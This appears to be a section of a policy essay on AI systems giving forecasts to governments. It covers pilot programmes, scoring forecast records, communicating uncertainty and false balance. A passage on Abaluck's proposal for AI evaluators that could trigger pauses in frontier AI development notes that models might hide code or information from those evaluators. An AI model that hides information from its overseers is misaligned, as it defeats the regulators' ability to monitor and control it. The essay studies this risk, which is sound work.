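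### When a pilot is worth its cost

A pilot can help if its result could change the decision. Suppose the state is considering 5,000 places in the sector programme, which has a 30% chance of working. Launching immediately would produce an average gain of $200 a place, or $1 million in total.

The state could instead run a randomised pilot and launch only if trainees' earnings rise by at least $2,000 a year. In a job-training trial of typical size, chance shifts the result by about $2,100 either way. A programme that works would therefore pass with a probability of 83%, and one that does nothing would pass with a probability of 17%. The average value of a place becomes

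0.30 × 0.83 × $24,000 − 0.70 × 0.17 × $10,000 ≈ $4,800,

or $24 million for 5,000 places. If the results take three years to arrive, discounting reduces this to about $22 million. That is $21 million more than launching at once, so the pilot is a good investment if it costs $5 million.

Now suppose the programme has a 90% chance of working. Launching at once is then worth $103 million, and only a clearly negative result would justify cancelling. The chance of avoiding a mistake in this way is worth less than $1 million, while a three-year wait costs almost $9 million, so the state should launch immediately. It could still learn from the launch by admitting applicants by lottery while places are scarce.

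These sums assume that the pilot's result would hold at other sites and at full scale. The San Jose programme's results did not hold when other organisations copied it.

The same reasoning can help an AI system choose what to list under "what would change the advice". McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measure the value of information in *Conditional Trees* by how far a forecaster *expects* it to move her estimate. A finding that would overturn the advice but almost certainly won't appear therefore scores low. They interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters about the risk that AI causes human extinction and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Those due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites. The exact multiple is unreliable because only eight people supplied the ratings, but asking "what would change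 your mind, and how likely is it?" takes an AI system almost no effort.

### Logging the advice and scoring it later

Experts have good reasons to avoid forecasts that someone can score. At a conference in June, Tetlock said that phrases such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, as Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports. He added that high-status forecasters have little to gain from giving numbers, because at best they tie, and they lose status if they are wrong. An AI system has no such reputation to protect, and a government can require it to give a number every time.

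An office that did not ask for the advice should store it before the decision, so that the record is trustworthy. The entry should contain the forecast for each option, the data that will be used to check it, and the date. It should also name the exact model and instructions used, so that nobody can later pick the best of several answers. When results arrive, analysts can check how often the outcomes fell within the forecast ranges and compare the forecasts' accuracy with that of a simple rule.

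A short forecasting record is weak evidence that a system is well calibrated. If a system's 80% ranges contain only 65% of outcomes, there is still a 12% chance that 16 or more of 20 outcomes will fall within them, making the system look well calibrated. Governments rarely evaluate twenty comparable policies in a few years. They could build a record faster by asking the system to forecast the results of every trial they fund, whether or not anyone needs the advice.

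If officials follow the system's advice, the log will also consist mostly of policies the system recommended. The system could then be rejecting excellent policies without anyone noticing. Trying a few rejected policies on a small scale would help reveal such mistakes.

AI developers also replace their models every few months, but a training programme takes years to show results. By the time a government has reason to trust a model, the developer may have withdrawn it. The government can partly solve this by putting each new model through a test like Vivalt's.

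None of this makes the system responsible for the decision. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official who spoke at the same event, wants to use predictions "up to the point of decision" and have a human take responsibility from there.

### Letting forecasts trigger regulation

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, June 2026) would give AI forecasts a much bigger role. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI "evaluators" with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each would estimate the probability of disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people, over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company's current plans went ahead. If the combined probability crossed a threshold, the regulator would step in, most naturally by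 pausing the development of more advanced models. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

The argument for this is that regulators may act too late if they wait until a model has shown a dangerous ability. Companies know much more than outsiders, and no human team could read all their code and notes every week.

Abaluck wants the evaluators to first prove themselves against human forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. In June the proposal described the best models as still behind superforecasters, but that gap had probably closed by July. Success on frequent events, however, is weak evidence of skill at estimating tiny probabilities of events that have never happened. Suppose one evaluator puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Twenty years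 without a catastrophe would have a probability of 82% if the first figure is right and 98% if the second is, so that record would barely help determine which evaluator was right. Yet a regulator with a threshold of 0.5% would have to pause the industry under the first estimate but not the second.

The proposal sets no threshold, except that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. Abaluck also concedes that the forecasts can show that some action is needed but not which one. Because the forecasts are conditional, they do not estimate how much a pause would reduce the risk.

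Companies and their models might also hide information from the evaluators. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties for companies that do, but doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code.

Forecasts this uncertain can reasonably trigger steps that are easy to reverse, such as an inspection by human experts. To justify halting an industry, a regulator would need either a very high forecast risk or separate evidence that the halt would help.

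### Officials want one number

In a possibly apocryphal story, an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A colleague of Manski's made the same objection, saying that the client needs a point estimate.

Manski answers that surveys show most ordinary people can make sensible predictions as probabilities, and sees no reason politicians should be worse at it. British practice supports him. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as ranges of probability since 1996, and by 2011 British ministries had to give a central estimate with upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws. The CBO's later work on the minimum wage also included ranges. If a budget rule requires a single figure, an adviser can give the middle of the range and print the range beside it.

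A more serious worry is that each member of a legislature may quote whichever end of the range suits them. Manski accepts that better information does not always improve the outcome of a political contest. But single numbers don't prevent selective quotation either. Opponents of the 2010 health reform quoted Holtz-Eakin's figure instead of the CBO's.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that scientists should be honest about what they don't know if they want people to believe what they do know. Experiments suggest that this honesty sometimes reduces trust, but usually only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five large studies in which people noticed the uncertainty around a figure and trusted the figure slightly less, with little sign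 of a backlash.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes an experiment in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States that used a plain-language summary about whether wearing glasses protects against Covid-19. Adding a margin of error made the summary seem less trustworthy to Norwegians, but the drop among Americans was smaller and could have been due to chance. But *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which students read news articles about cancer research and rated scientists as more trustworthy if they had pointed out the limits of their own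 work.

People in the glasses trials also became less willing to wear glasses when they learned how uncertain the benefit was. That is a sensible reaction to weak evidence. Advice should therefore be judged by whether it leads officials to rely on good forecasts and ignore bad ones, rather than by how much they trust it.

General warnings do not seem to achieve this for AI systems. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about risk made people trust AI health information less on every measure, but did not change how confident they were in their decisions about whether to rely on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which hedging by an AI system led people to accept fewer of its answers but did not make those people more accurate. It also cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a system's observed accuracy had more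 effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its advice.

Some ways of displaying uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people agreed with the AI more when it showed uncertainty for individual words or word fragments, and checked fewer outside sources when it showed uncertainty for the relations within an answer. These experiments tested members of the public, mostly on health questions and simple facts, so officials choosing a policy may behave differently. But the findings favour showing a system's past record next to each forecast over giving a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

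### Lead in petrol and the danger of false balance

An adviser can also overstate uncertainty, and interested parties may encourage this. The tobacco industry used to argue that the health effects of smoking were uncertain, according to a panel discussion published by the National Academies. Journalists have since become better at avoiding *false balance*, which means presenting a well-supported view and a weak one as equals. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Baruch Fischhoff warns that experts can do harm by presenting their knowledge so hesitantly that other people's overstated claims displace it.

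Some policies deserve an unqualified recommendation, such as removing lead from petrol. If a government still allowed leaded petrol for cars, an AI system should tell it to stop, without adding that opinions differ. Lead damages children's brains, and researchers have found no safe level of exposure. In the United States, average lead levels in people's blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because petrol contained less and less lead.

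The advice to remove lead from petrol can be unqualified because it passes the checks in the model note. Many countries removed lead at different times and saw blood levels fall, so the conclusion does not depend on one choice of comparison. Doctors can measure lead in each child's blood, so researchers can observe the steps between the policy and its effect. Refiners had affordable substitutes. No plausible set of welfare weights makes slightly cheaper petrol worth the harm to children. The size of some effects, such as the reduction in crime, is still uncertain, but no figure in the credible range would reverse the recommendation. For the death penalty, the range includes both an increase and a decrease in homicides, and people would still disagree about the policy if they knew its effect.

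Climate policy contains questions of both kinds. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) criticises two American reports from 2025. One, from the Department of Energy, firmly rejects policies based on mainstream climate research, and the other, from the National Academies, ignores the arguments of contrarian researchers. Manski accuses both camps of claiming more certainty than the science supports, and suggests treating climate policy as insurance against the worst outcomes (proposal summarised in Northwestern University, 2026).

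His criticism is persuasive about how fast to cut emissions, since that depends on the cost of cutting them and the damage future warming will do. Extending it to whether greenhouse gases warm the planet would be false balance, because many independent lines of evidence have established that they do. An AI system advising on a carbon tax should state the warming effect without hedging, give a wide range for the damage the tax would prevent, and show how the best tax rate changes across that range.
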